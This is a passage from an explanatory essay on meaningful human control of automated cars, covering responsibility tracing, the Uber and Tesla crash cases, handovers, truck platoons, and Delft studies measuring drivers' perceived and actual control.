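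| D: Understanding of responsibility | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower of C and D for each person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If rows A and B also score 5, the cascade gives a final score of 5 out of 5, even though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this kind of case to illustrate a failure of tracing. The assessor could fix this by first taking the lower of C and D for each person, and then finding the person with the highest result. The engineer and driver would score 1, as the condition implies.

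Verhagen and colleagues asked five experts about the cascade while looking for ways to measure human control over firefighting robots. All five had published on meaningful human control. Most thought the cascade was valuable, though some said it misses aspects of tracing, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. They advised assessors to look at all the critical scores, not only the last one. This is good advice, but the example above shows that assessors also need the individual ratings behind those scores.

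The experts also opposed setting a pass mark, because the ratings are subjective and designers should aim for the highest score they can reach. This advice is harder to follow for an authority that must either approve or refuse a car. One expert suggested that a human should decide whether a system meets the condition, using the scores as an indication.

Another expert proposed a more objective test for row C. The assessor chooses a situation, asks the operator what the robot will do in it, and then has the robot perform the task to check the prediction. The test would be easy to adapt to cars. In 2016, an assessor could have asked Autopilot users whether their car would brake for a truck crossing the road, and compared their answers with the car's behavior on a test track.

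### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber to supervise it and intervene if necessary. The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, and the software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car needed to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car drove itself, and had not designed the system to alert the driver. Vasquez did not act until the last second before the impact.

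The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the immediate cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of its safety drivers and its lack of measures against their complacency.

The Florida crash fits the table's engineer and driver better than this case does. Vasquez was a trained employee whose whole job was to supervise the car. If she knew that it might neither brake nor warn her, she arguably met both requirements, which would satisfy the tracing condition. Her responsibility would then trace back to her decision to look at her phone, much as the drunk driver's traces back to his decision to drink.

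The comparison is unfair to her in one respect. Nobody has to drink before driving, but Uber gave her a task that people are known to do badly, and left her to do it alone after it had stopped putting two employees in each car. Calvert and colleagues therefore doubt her ability to do the task. Santoni de Sio and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person blamed for something they could not control. Whether Vasquez was in that position depends on whether she could have kept watching and on what Uber's managers knew about safety drivers who stop watching.

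Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her part in the death against Uber's.

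### The Miami verdict

A jury did compare a driver's fault with a manufacturer's in a civil case about another Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

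On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded $129 million in compensation, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had settled with the victims separately. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that he was entirely at fault, partly because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. This closely resembles the case in which the driver accepts responsibility but overrates the car, while the manufacturer knows the car's limits but thinks the driver must answer for them.

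The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to the company. That left no gap in liability, but it does not rule out a responsibility gap. A court can divide all the fault between parties who each meet only half of the tracing condition, even if no one both understood the car and accepted responsibility for its limits. The condition also requires a human being, and the verdict does not identify an engineer or manager at the company who should have acted.

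The verdict could still affect tracing in future cars. A manufacturer that has to pay when drivers trust its cars too much has a reason to make someone in the company responsible for preventing that. If that person knows the car's limits and has the authority to change the design, they meet both tracing requirements.

### Could the earlier choice foresee the harm?

All these verdicts rely on an earlier choice, and the drunk driver's choice is an unusually convenient example because everybody knows that alcohol impairs driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the philosopher Manuel Vargas on how popular tracing is among theorists of responsibility, but they do not discuss his objection to it, which he set out in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005).

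Vargas starts from a widely accepted knowledge requirement, that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could reasonably have foreseen it at some suitable earlier time. He then describes ordinary cases in which we hold someone responsible although no earlier choice seems to meet this requirement. In the best known, Jeff, a middle manager, lays off some employees rudely and inconsiderately. His rudeness is now second nature, but it began at the age of 15, when he decided to become more of a jerk because he thought it would make him popular with girls. Most of us would blame Jeff for how he treated his employees. If we do so by tracing his behaviour to that decision, we must explain how a 15-year-old could have foreseen these layoffs. Vargas concludes that we have to give up the knowledge requirement, our reliance on tracing, or some of our ordinary judgements about who is responsible.

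John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in "The Truth about Tracing" (2009) that each of Vargas's cases has an acceptable explanation. In some, no tracing is necessary, because the person is either not responsible or is responsible for what they do at the time. In the others, they argue, Vargas describes the outcome too precisely. The young Jeff could not have foreseen that he would be rude to these employees on this day, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly at some point, which they consider enough to hold him responsible.

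The dispute applies directly to a driver who tapped "accept" on the car's screen without reading the manual when he first enabled the steering feature. Suppose that a year later, the car fails to detect a crossing truck while he is looking at the scenery.

On Vargas's argument, the driver's tap on the screen is a poor basis for holding him responsible for the crash. He had no idea then that crossing trucks would be a problem, and tapping a screen gave him no reason to suspect it. One could reply that he would have known if he had read the manual. That reply works only if the manual described this limit clearly and people can reasonably be expected to read manuals, though few owners do, according to the NTSB's Christopher Hart.

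Fischer and Tognazzini's reply makes it easier to blame the driver. He did not need to foresee a truck, only that using the feature without knowing its limits might cause a collision, and almost any adult could foresee that. But the description of what he could foresee cannot be too general. Any driver can foresee that driving may lead to a crash, and that does not make every driver responsible for every crash. Tracing works in Jeff's case because his bad behaviour results from exactly what was wrong with his decision. By the same reasoning, the driver's failure to read the manual counts against him if the crash results from a limit the manual described. If it results from an undisclosed fault or a later software update, reading the manual would not have helped, and his tap is irrelevant.

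Tracing often does not need to go back as far as the tap. The Florida driver received repeated warnings on his last trip, and Vasquez and McGee turned to their phones shortly before the crashes. Drivers can easily foresee the danger of looking away from the road at the time, so Vargas's objection has little force against tracing responsibility to these choices.

The foreseeability objection is stronger for engineers, whose decisions may precede a crash by years. An engineer who sets how long a driver may go without touching the wheel cannot foresee a particular truck in Florida. But she can foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention and that some of them will meet an obstacle the car does not recognise. If Fischer and Tognazzini's reply justifies blaming the driver for his tap, it also justifies blaming her.

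Whichever side of this dispute is right, that doesn't settle whether the car was under meaningful human control. The drunk driver is responsible for his crash even though he was not in control when it happened, and a driver who is to blame for not reading the manual still doesn't know what his car cannot do. The 2018 wording of the tracing condition obscures this difference between responsibility and control. A driver who has a manual but hasn't read it is arguably "in the position to" understand the system, so he could satisfy the condition without understanding it.

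Later Delft work by Calvert and Mecacci (2020), *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, is stricter. It divides tracing into "knowledge and capacity" and "moral awareness". Knowledge comes from training and experience, and training includes both formal driving lessons and informal learning such as reading the manual. Under this scheme, a manual the driver has not read adds nothing to his knowledge. Moral awareness requires him to understand and accept that he is responsible for what the car does. A recorded tap on "accept" may help a manufacturer show that he did, but it isn't evidence that he understood the car.

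## Handovers between car and driver

In a dual-mode vehicle, a handover transfers the driving task from the automation to a person, or the reverse. A driver who knows the car's limits and accepts responsibility for it can still crash if the car returns control too late for the driver to act.

### How a control gap opens

The Florida crash involved a control gap, meaning that neither the driver nor the vehicle was doing what the people involved intended. A control gap can occur without a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what happened. In Arizona, nobody was protecting Elaine Herzberg in the seconds before the crash, but there was no responsibility gap if Rafaela Vasquez satisfied the tracing condition.

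Some control gaps start with mode confusion, a person's misunderstanding of what state a system is in. For example, a driver may take his hands off the wheel believing that lane keeping is on, when it has just switched itself off. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) warn in *Meaningful human control* that a car and its driver can get into a dangerous situation when each operates as if the other were in control.

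Other control gaps open because a handover takes time. Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway at 100 km/h and approaches roadworks where the lane markings disappear. Four things have to happen in order, and tracking and tracing can fail at each step.

| Step | What has to happen | How tracking can fail | How tracing can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | The car detects that it will soon be unable to steer | It notices nothing and drives on, against the driver's plan to arrive safely | Nobody at the manufacturer has taken on the job of finding such limits |
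| Warning | The car alerts the driver early and clearly | The alert comes too late for the driver's intentions to affect anything | The driver doesn't know what the alert means or what it asks of him |
| Awareness | The driver works out where other vehicles are and what is about to happen | He forms an intention he would not have formed if he had seen everything | He must answer for a situation that he has had no chance to understand |
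| Action | The driver steers or brakes, and the automation gives way | The automation resists him or takes control back | Nobody can tell afterwards whether he or the software caused the swerve |

Let W be the time between the warning and the moment when the automation can no longer cope, and let D be the time the driver needs after the warning before he can drive properly. If D is longer than W, a gap of D − W opens at the roadworks, during which nobody is driving properly. If W is 10 seconds and D is 15, the gap lasts 5 seconds and the car covers about 140 metres in that time.

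If the automation fails silently, with no warning to the driver, the gap lasts until the driver notices the failure and responds. A level 3 car is supposed to issue a takeover request, so its safety depends on W. A level 2 car is not required to do this, so its driver also has to catch silent failures.

### How long drivers need

Estimates of take-over time vary widely, partly because researchers define taking over differently. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to make their first response. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a device or doing another visual task.

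Drivers can respond before they understand the situation. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments from 2017 in which drivers needed up to 20 seconds to regain a good picture of the traffic, and sometimes more than 30 seconds to prepare and take over. Neither figure is a good estimate of how fast someone brakes in an emergency, because the 20-second figure comes from a laboratory and the 30-second figure from non-critical handovers, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

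Together, these results suggest that a driver may well turn the wheel some seconds before he knows what is beside him. If a motorcycle is there, the car responds to his intention to change lanes but not to the motorcycle's presence, which is a reason not to. In Veluwenkamp's terms, the car tracks his motivating reason but not a normative one.

The Florida driver may have had 10.4 seconds, which was ample for a first response but only about half the time some drivers in the laboratory needed to understand the traffic around them. Without a warning, he could use those seconds only if he was already looking at the road.

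The evidence on whether drivers watch the road is discouraging. Suryana reviews interview research that found that long-term users of Tesla's Autopilot watched the road as passengers would, and that some had slept at the wheel.

Some drivers use the attention they save when the car steers to look for other dangers. One Tesla driver whose interview Suryana analysed had stopped thinking about his lane position and looked further ahead instead. Another trusted the car to keep to its lane and simply paid less attention to it. These are drivers' own accounts, so they show that both happen but not how often.

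### Matching the task to the driver's skills

Time is only part of the problem, because a handover also requires abilities that the driver may have lost or never had. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, proposed a framework for working out what a driver must still be able to do as the automation takes on more. It combines Michon's three levels of driving (strategic, tactical and operational) with a distinction that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen drew in 1983 between three kinds of behaviour:

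- Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic, such as keeping a car in its lane on a bend.
- Rule-based behaviour applies a learned rule to a familiar situation, such as giving way at a junction.
- Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of how things work, because no learned rule fits. Finding a way round an unexpected road closure is an example.

Lane-keeping systems change the kind of behaviour needed to keep a car in its lane. An experienced driver steers by skill. Once the car steers, the driver has to apply rules to recognise from a dashboard symbol that the system is on. He also needs to know how it detects lanes to judge whether it will cope with roadworks ahead. Most drivers have years of practice at steering but hardly any at making this judgement.

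A driver who takes over at roadworks has a few seconds to work out what has gone wrong, remember how to override the car, and steer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation also weakens manual skills, because operators stop practising them. A driver who has let the car steer for a year may therefore be worse at steering in the situations that the car cannot handle.

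The remedy for a driver's failure to take over thus depends on why the driver failed. Lessons might help someone who does not know when lane keeping stops working, and regular manual driving might help someone whose steering skills have declined. If the task requires a person to solve an unfamiliar problem in two seconds, the only remedy is to change the car.

### Truck platoons

In a truck platoon, several trucks drive close together, and each following truck automatically copies the speed and direction of the leader. The short gaps reduce air resistance and save fuel. In Calvert and colleagues' example, the trucks are 0.3 seconds apart, which is about 7 metres at 80 km/h. A following driver may let go of the wheel and the pedals but is supposed to monitor the system.

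The driver of a following truck in a platoon can do very little with what he sees. The truck ahead blocks almost his whole view of the road, and the 0.3-second gap is too short for a person to react. If the truck ahead braked hard and his own did not, he would hit it even if he was paying attention. Calvert and colleagues therefore argue that he should not be responsible for how his truck moves while it is in the platoon, and that sudden evasive manoeuvres should be up to the lead driver.

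When a truck platoon breaks up, several drivers have to take over at once, and some of the following drivers may not be ready. Calvert and colleagues want the system to keep the lead driver informed about the state of the trucks and of the drivers behind, and to brief the following drivers before they resume manual driving.

The main example is an invented case in which a lead driver is taking a platoon to the port of Rotterdam. He dislikes the signposted exit because of earlier bad experiences, so he drives past it without telling anyone. Some of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and take the exit. The rest follow him and end up stranded in a provincial town. The head of the company, Mr Bos, fires everyone who did not arrive on time, because each of them had a working steering wheel.

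Calvert and colleagues think that Bos treats the following drivers unfairly. The lead driver had meaningful control because the platoon responded to his intention to drive on and his plan to avoid the exit, and because he knew that he was setting the route and would have to answer for it. The stranded drivers did not have meaningful control, because their trucks responded to his plan rather than their own. Calvert and colleagues think the drivers who took the exit also lacked it, and call them lucky because their trucks would have carried them past the exit if they had not grabbed the wheel.

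This last argument applies equally to an ordinary truck, which also goes past the exit if its driver does not turn the wheel, yet nobody concludes that its driver lacks control. The platoon differs because it blocks the drivers' view and gives them nothing to do, which makes them less likely to notice the exit. The important issue is whether each driver had a fair chance to notice the exit and act.

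Bos also has a better case than the paper allows. Calvert and colleagues say earlier in the paper that joining and leaving the platoon remain the following driver's task at all times. If so, taking the exit was each driver's own job. Firing the drivers was then unfair only if they could not reasonably have seen the exit coming, which is plausible for a driver looking at the back of another truck from 7 metres away.

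The proposed solution is to let a truck follow the lead truck only as long as the lead driver's reasons are compatible with those of its own driver. Each truck would be given its destination and would leave the platoon by itself at its exit. This would remove the handover, and it is another case in which more automation gives people more control. The trucks would only need to compare two routes, which is much easier than recognising a hazard.

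### Four demands on a handover

The platoon example shows that a driver's responsibility should depend on what he is able to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make this one of four properties that a system needs to be under meaningful human control. They wanted to turn tracking and tracing into something designers could work with. Each property sets a requirement for handovers.

**A defined moral domain of operation.** A moral operational design domain, which Kozlovski considered for the gambler's car, limits a system to what it both can and ought to do. People can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but ought not to. For cars, the domain would include reasons such as avoiding accidents, saving travel time and giving older people more independence. A car might have to hand over, or refuse to start its automation, where it is technically able to drive but should not. The idea of enforcing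 such limits comes from aircraft that prevent a pilot from flying outside safe bounds. Under the proposal, the moral limits would remain blurred, and people would be able to decide when to depart from them.

The driver and the car each need a suitable representation of the task, the surroundings, each other's limits and who is doing what, and the two representations must be compatible. Otherwise, each may wait for the other to brake. The car's representation of the driver matters as much as the driver's representation of the car, because if the car wrongly detects that the driver is watching, it will warn him too late.

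**Responsibility matched to ability and authority.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take this from work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues on cooperation between people and machines. An agent's ability to control the system should be at least as great as its authority to do so, and its authority at least as great as its responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A driver always has the authority to grab the wheel. But if the car alerts the driver only at the last second, the driver lacks the ability to steer to safety and so should not bear the responsibility. The following driver in a platoon is in the same position. Ability includes a person's skills and alertness, and the tools and time available.

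**Explicit links to responsible people.** Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time, which the authors call the forward link. It should also be easy to trace any outcome to the human decisions that led to it, which they call the backward link. This requires records of decisions about design, use and policy. After a failed handover, investigators would need to know who was driving at each moment, what the car displayed, and who chose the timing of the alert. The authors acknowledge that this requirement is probably stricter than the original tracing condition.

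The car in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' example would have trouble meeting these demands. Its driver may take his hands off the wheel but must supervise it constantly. The car does not check whether he is doing so, and when he needs to take over, it shows a message and sounds a loud alarm. Its manufacturer advertises how much it can do by itself, which misleads the driver about its abilities. The paper also calls the car "conditionally automated", which is SAE's term for level 3, whereas constant supervision is a requirement of level 2. A driver who went by the label might think that he could look away.

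The paper describes the four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and as matters of degree. A system definitely fails the test for meaningful human control only if it completely lacks one of them, and almost no car does. How much of each is enough remains an open question. The properties are therefore more useful for finding weak points in a design than for deciding whether a car passes.

### What Tesla drivers reported

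Two Delft studies looked for signs of tracking and tracing in what users said. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) used 103 interviews that colleagues had already conducted with drivers testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, of which 99 remained after quality checks. The system was level 2, for city streets as well as motorways, and Tesla told its testers that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

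The researchers wanted to know whether drivers felt safe and trusted the car when it tracked their reasons. They searched the transcripts for words about driving tasks, such as "brake", within 20 words of a word about safety or trust. They then read each passage and judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. They considered only the drivers' own reasons about manoeuvres and operations. Each cell in the table gives the number of passages in which the car did what the driver expected, followed by the number in which it did not.

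| Driving task | Felt safe | Felt unsafe | Trusted the car | Lacked trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 / 2 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Braking | 19 / 7 | 0 / 21 | 8 / 2 | 1 / 5 |
| Changing lanes | 9 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Keeping in lane | 11 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **Total** | **41 / 13** | **0 / 37** | **22 / 2** | **1 / 9** |

All 37 passages about feeling unsafe described a car that did not do what the driver wanted. This is weaker evidence of a link between the two than it seems, because the researchers judged both from the same passage. A driver who complains that the car's braking felt unsafe is already saying that he expected it to brake differently.

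In 13 passages, drivers felt safe although the car had not met their expectations. Some gave the car the benefit of the doubt. One described it choosing a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster seconds later. Others felt safe because they could take over easily. One kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and another braked manually whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast.

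Those last cases may not be failures of tracking under the Delft account's definition, because "the system" includes the driver. A car and driver who together stop at the sign have responded to the reason for stopping. The study examined only the car, so it counted an easy and successful handover as a failure. A driver who corrects the car without difficulty is arguably in a better position than one who has never needed to correct it.

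In a more worrying account, one driver had to brake when a truck tried to turn into his lane, because he had not realised how long its trailer was. He mentioned this while explaining how comfortable and relaxed he was with the system. According to the study's summary, drivers always lost trust and felt unsafe when the car failed to do what they expected in a dangerous situation, but his account looks like an exception.

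The search method also missed drivers who described braking without using the word. It counted "comfort" as a sign of both safety and trust, so the safety and trust results are not independent.

In the follow-up, Suryana used the same 99 interviews to assess both conditions. For tracking, he added the manufacturer's reasons to the driver's and took both to be expectations about safety. For each of four features, he asked whether it worked as Tesla described and whether the driver felt safe with it or trusted it.

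Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both conditions in more than 80% of the passages about them. Results were more mixed for emergency braking and collision warnings. One driver credited the car with braking for a vehicle he had not seen. Another had to steer around a piece of wood on the motorway because the car had not reacted to it. Others described "phantom braking", in which the car brakes when there is no obstacle.

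Sometimes the car did what Tesla intended and still displeased its driver, for example by warning him about a vehicle 200 metres ahead that had plenty of time to turn. In the interviews, whenever a feature did not work as Tesla described, the driver viewed it negatively. But Tesla's description is a limited standard, because a car can do everything its maker promises and still have a dangerous blind spot.

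Suryana applied the tracing condition only to the driver, because Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible. He looked for knowledge (staying alert with hands on the wheel), the ability to correct the car, and acceptance of responsibility. Drivers described keeping both hands on the wheel in 39 interviews and only one in 13. In 16 interviews, hand position depended on the driving mode, with some drivers taking more care with Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot. Nineteen drivers agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility.

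Some drivers followed the instruction about hands without fulfilling its purpose. One rested a hand on the wheel so that its weight would prevent warnings. Another put his hands under the wheel on quiet motorways and jiggled it whenever a prompt appeared. In both cases, the car's sensor would have registered the driver as complying.

Having hands on the wheel is a poor test of a driver's knowledge, since a driver may hold the wheel for years without learning which obstacles the car misses. Suryana kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so if only four had said that Tesla was responsible, their view would not appear in the results.

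The results probably look better than they would for ordinary drivers, because the interviewers recruited mostly through online groups of Tesla enthusiasts and Tesla selected its Beta testers partly by their safety scores. If some of these drivers jiggled the wheel to silence the prompts, less careful and less interested owners are unlikely to do better.

### Steering together or taking turns

An interviewer learns what drivers remember and are willing to say, but cannot check it against what they did. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to do both in a driving simulator. They compared two ways of dividing the steering:

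- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer at the same time. Each applies force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel what the car is trying to do and push against it.
- In traded control, one or the other steers. The automation lets go when the driver turns the wheel with more than a small force. It gradually takes over again once he has applied less than that for a second.

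Twenty-four students and researchers at Delft, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a rural road with one lane in each direction. The car kept to 50 km/h, and they had no pedals. They had to overtake slower vehicles by swerving into the oncoming lane. After practising, each person drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four in each of the two modes.

On every automated drive, the car failed once without warning. It steered across the path of a motorcyclist and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might make such mistakes and that they needed to step in.

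The researchers recorded how each person steered, and after each drive they asked for ratings from 1 to 10. They based the questions on three of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' four properties and left out the fourth, the moral domain, because it was the same in both modes. Participants rated, for example, whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible.

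They had predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes, and four of them appeared. Sizes are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react to the failure | Shorter | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Lower | Lower by 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Longer by 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | More | More by 1.37 |
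| Steering conflict, reversals and jerkiness | Less | No clear difference |
| Deviation from the car's planned path | More | No clear difference |

The two largest effects are partly due to how the researchers defined their measures. In shared control, they counted a takeover each time the driver began to push against the automation. In traded control, they counted one each time the automation disengaged, and it then stayed off while the driver kept steering. The modes themselves therefore almost guarantee more takeovers in shared control. The researchers also timed reactions from these same events. Time to collision does not depend on these definitions, and on that measure shared control had a real but modest advantage.

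Participants also rated shared control higher on control, understanding of the car, cooperation with it, safety and trust. The researchers treat these differences as exploratory because they had not predicted them. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

The study mainly tested whether the two kinds of measure agree, and mostly they did not. The researchers had predicted 15 links between a rating and a behaviour, for instance that people who reacted faster would feel more in control. Only one prediction was supported, that drivers would feel less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed against each other more (p = 0.001). Another link was significant but the opposite of what was predicted, as drivers who took longer to react felt more in control (p = 0.014). There was no clear evidence for the other 13.

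With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would come out significant by chance even if no links existed. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033. The result about feeling understood meets this stricter threshold, but the surprising result about reaction times does not. The sample was also small, so the study could easily have missed real links. It shows that these ratings did little to predict these measures, not that feelings and behaviour are unrelated.

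If drivers who feel more in control really do react more slowly, that is a problem for measuring control by asking drivers. George and colleagues consider whether feeling in control made people complacent and therefore slow. They think the comparison of modes contradicts this, because shared control had both higher ratings of control and faster reactions. But their statistical model already accounted for the mode, so the link concerns differences within each mode, and complacency remains possible. They also suggest that people who react late have to make a larger correction, which makes them feel more in control.

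The researchers acknowledge many limits. The participants were few, young and mostly academic, and they faced no real danger. Both modes were deliberately simple, without the alarms a real car might use. The failures were also far more frequent than on the road. Someone who has just seen the car steer at a motorcyclist will watch it closely on the next drive, but the Florida driver had little such reason to watch his car.

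### Feeling in control and being in control

The simulator study gives a strong reason for caution about using drivers' reported feelings as evidence of meaningful human control, even though they are much easier to collect than evidence of what a car would do in many situations. The automation followed a prerecorded path and took no account of drivers or their intentions, yet participants' ratings of how well it understood them rose as conflict on the steering wheel fell.

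George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding through careful tuning, without making the car more adaptive. This might improve comfort, but a manufacturer could also raise ratings of mutual understanding by softening the steering wheel while the car responded to exactly the same reasons as before, which would not improve tracking. The researchers also say that drivers may feel in control when they have limited ability to influence the outcome.

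The case for using feelings as evidence is stronger for tracing, because part of that condition concerns whether a person is aware of being responsible, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. The participants' high ratings are therefore direct evidence that they accepted responsibility. But they accepted it because the researchers had told them to intervene, and they did so in both modes, regardless of how well each mode equipped them to act. Someone can feel responsible for a collision that nobody in his position could have prevented. Under the property that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues took from Flemisch, a system is at fault when a driver's responsibility exceeds his ability, even if he is willing to accept blame.

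Keeping drivers aware of their responsibility may even conflict with making cars safer. One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Similarly, some of the simulator participants said they felt more responsible when they distrusted the car or were overtaking, and less responsible on a straight, empty road. If Suryana is right, a car that handles more situations well will leave its driver feeling less responsible for the few it cannot handle. It would be perverse to make a car worse to keep its driver alert. The alternative is to stop relying on the driver in the situations the car cannot handle, and to find somebody else who satisfies the tracing condition.

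Drivers' feelings still matter to safety, because a driver who overrates the car stops watching it. These feelings are useful evidence when researchers compare them with what the driver and the car can do. The prediction test proposed for firefighting robots could provide that comparison if researchers also asked drivers how confident they were. Confident drivers who predict wrongly have a control gap that could become dangerous in some situations.

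Drivers' complaints deserve more weight than their reports of feeling in control. When a driver complains that the car braked for nothing, he describes a particular occasion on which it did not respond to his reasons, and an engineer can check the recording. But a driver may feel in control only because he has not yet met a situation in which he isn't. The driver in the Florida crash would very likely have said he felt in control if a researcher had asked him that morning.

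## Measuring and programming responsiveness to reasons

Drivers' feelings are a poor guide to control, so some researchers at Delft have tried to measure control from the car's decisions. They must choose which reasons to include and how to weight them. They must also consider more than what the car did in one situation, because tracking, like Nozick's conditionals, concerns what would happen if circumstances were different. Suryana has done much of this work, but Calvert and Mecacci had already quantified control in 2020.

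### Control as a number

Calvert and Mecacci treat control as a matter of degree and think no system could reach 100%, because people's reasons nearly always conflict to some extent. A score is therefore most useful for comparisons, such as whether a car has improved since an earlier test. A complete formula would have to cover every human value, which they consider unrealistic, so they worked out a single case in which an SAE level 4 car catches up with a cyclist on a two-way city street and must decide when to overtake.

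They add the two conditions together:

- MHC = Tracking + Tracing
- Tracking = Safety + Promptness
- Tracing = Knowledge × Capacity

Tracking covers two human reasons, which are to avoid endangering the cyclist and to keep the trip short. Tracing covers how much experience the car or driver has and how well earlier attempts went. The model leaves out moral awareness by assuming that the driver or the designers know their role. Each part has its own formula:

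- Safety = [log(a₁w/v) + log(a₂u/v)] / b, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 as 1
- Promptness = c₁/T^(1/c) + (1 − c₁)(v₀ − |v − v₀|)/v₀
- Knowledge = d₁ + (1 − 1/k^h)(1 − d₁)
- Capacity = d₂ + (1 − qm/k)(1 − d₂)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Sideways distance from the car to the cyclist | Varies |
| u | Distance from the car to the centre line | Varies |
| v, v₀ | The car's speed and its desired speed | v₀ = 12 m/s |
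| T | Time the car takes to get past the cyclist | Varies |
| k, m | Encounters with cyclists so far, and how many went badly | Vary |
| a₁, a₂, b | Adjust the safety formula | 1, 1, 5 |
| c, c₁ | Set how fast promptness falls, and how much delay counts against speed | 3, 0.8 |
| d₁, d₂ | Starting levels of knowledge and capacity | 0.4, 0.5 |
| h | Sets how fast knowledge grows | Not stated |
| q | Penalty for bad encounters | 2 |

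Safety should rise when the car leaves more room or drives more slowly. Promptness falls as the delay grows. An encounter goes badly if the cyclist swerves into the car's path while the car is passing.

The car overtakes when 2 × Knowledge × Capacity × Safety is greater than Promptness. The factor of 2 only makes the two sides comparable in scale. Promptness falls with delay, so the longer the car waits, the more readily it overtakes.

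### One encounter worked through

Suppose the car has met ten cyclists and one encounter went badly. If h is 1, Knowledge is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.94 and Capacity is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, so Tracing is about 0.85. The car could now pass at 12 m/s (43 km/h), 0.7 metres from the cyclist and 0.5 metres from the centre line.

The safety formula then gives (−2.84 − 3.18)/5, or about −1.2, which counts as 0. With these constants, Safety is above 0 only if w × u exceeds v², which is 144 square metres at this speed, and the lane in the model has only 1.2 metres to spare. A car that followed the printed formulas would therefore never overtake, but the car in the published simulation does. Either the printed formula or one of the values must differ from what Calvert and Mecacci used.

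The decision rule still makes sense if we simply assume a value for Safety, say 0.3:

| Delay | Promptness | 2 × Tracing × Safety | Decision | MHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.60 | 0.51 | Wait | 1.75 |
| 27 seconds | 0.47 | 0.51 | Overtake | 1.61 |

The gap is as safe after 27 seconds as it was after 8, but the car now accepts it because the required Safety value has fallen from 0.35 to 0.28. The model accepts less safety for the cyclist as the driver's delay grows, whereas the two-rule algorithm would have followed only the more distal reason.

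The example also shows that the score measures how far the car satisfied two reasons on one occasion, not whether its behaviour would change if the reasons did. The software is the same in both rows and would respond to any given change in the same way, yet its control score drops because the trip is going less well. To measure tracking, Calvert and Mecacci would have to change the reasons and record whether the car's behaviour changed with them.

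The simulation ran for 200 encounters of up to a minute each. The cyclist rode at 4 m/s and weaved from side to side, partly at random. Once the car began to overtake, it carried on even if the cyclist moved towards it. After each bad encounter, it increased the gap it aimed to leave by a centimetre. As the car gained experience, bad encounters became rarer, it overtook sooner, and its control score rose. Nothing in the simulation led it to pass more slowly than its desired speed.

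Part of the rise follows from the formula, because Knowledge depends only on the number of encounters and climbs from 0.4 towards 1 whether or not the car learns anything. The experience also belongs to the car, and no person in this model understands the car better after 200 encounters than after one, so the rise in Knowledge is not a gain in tracing.

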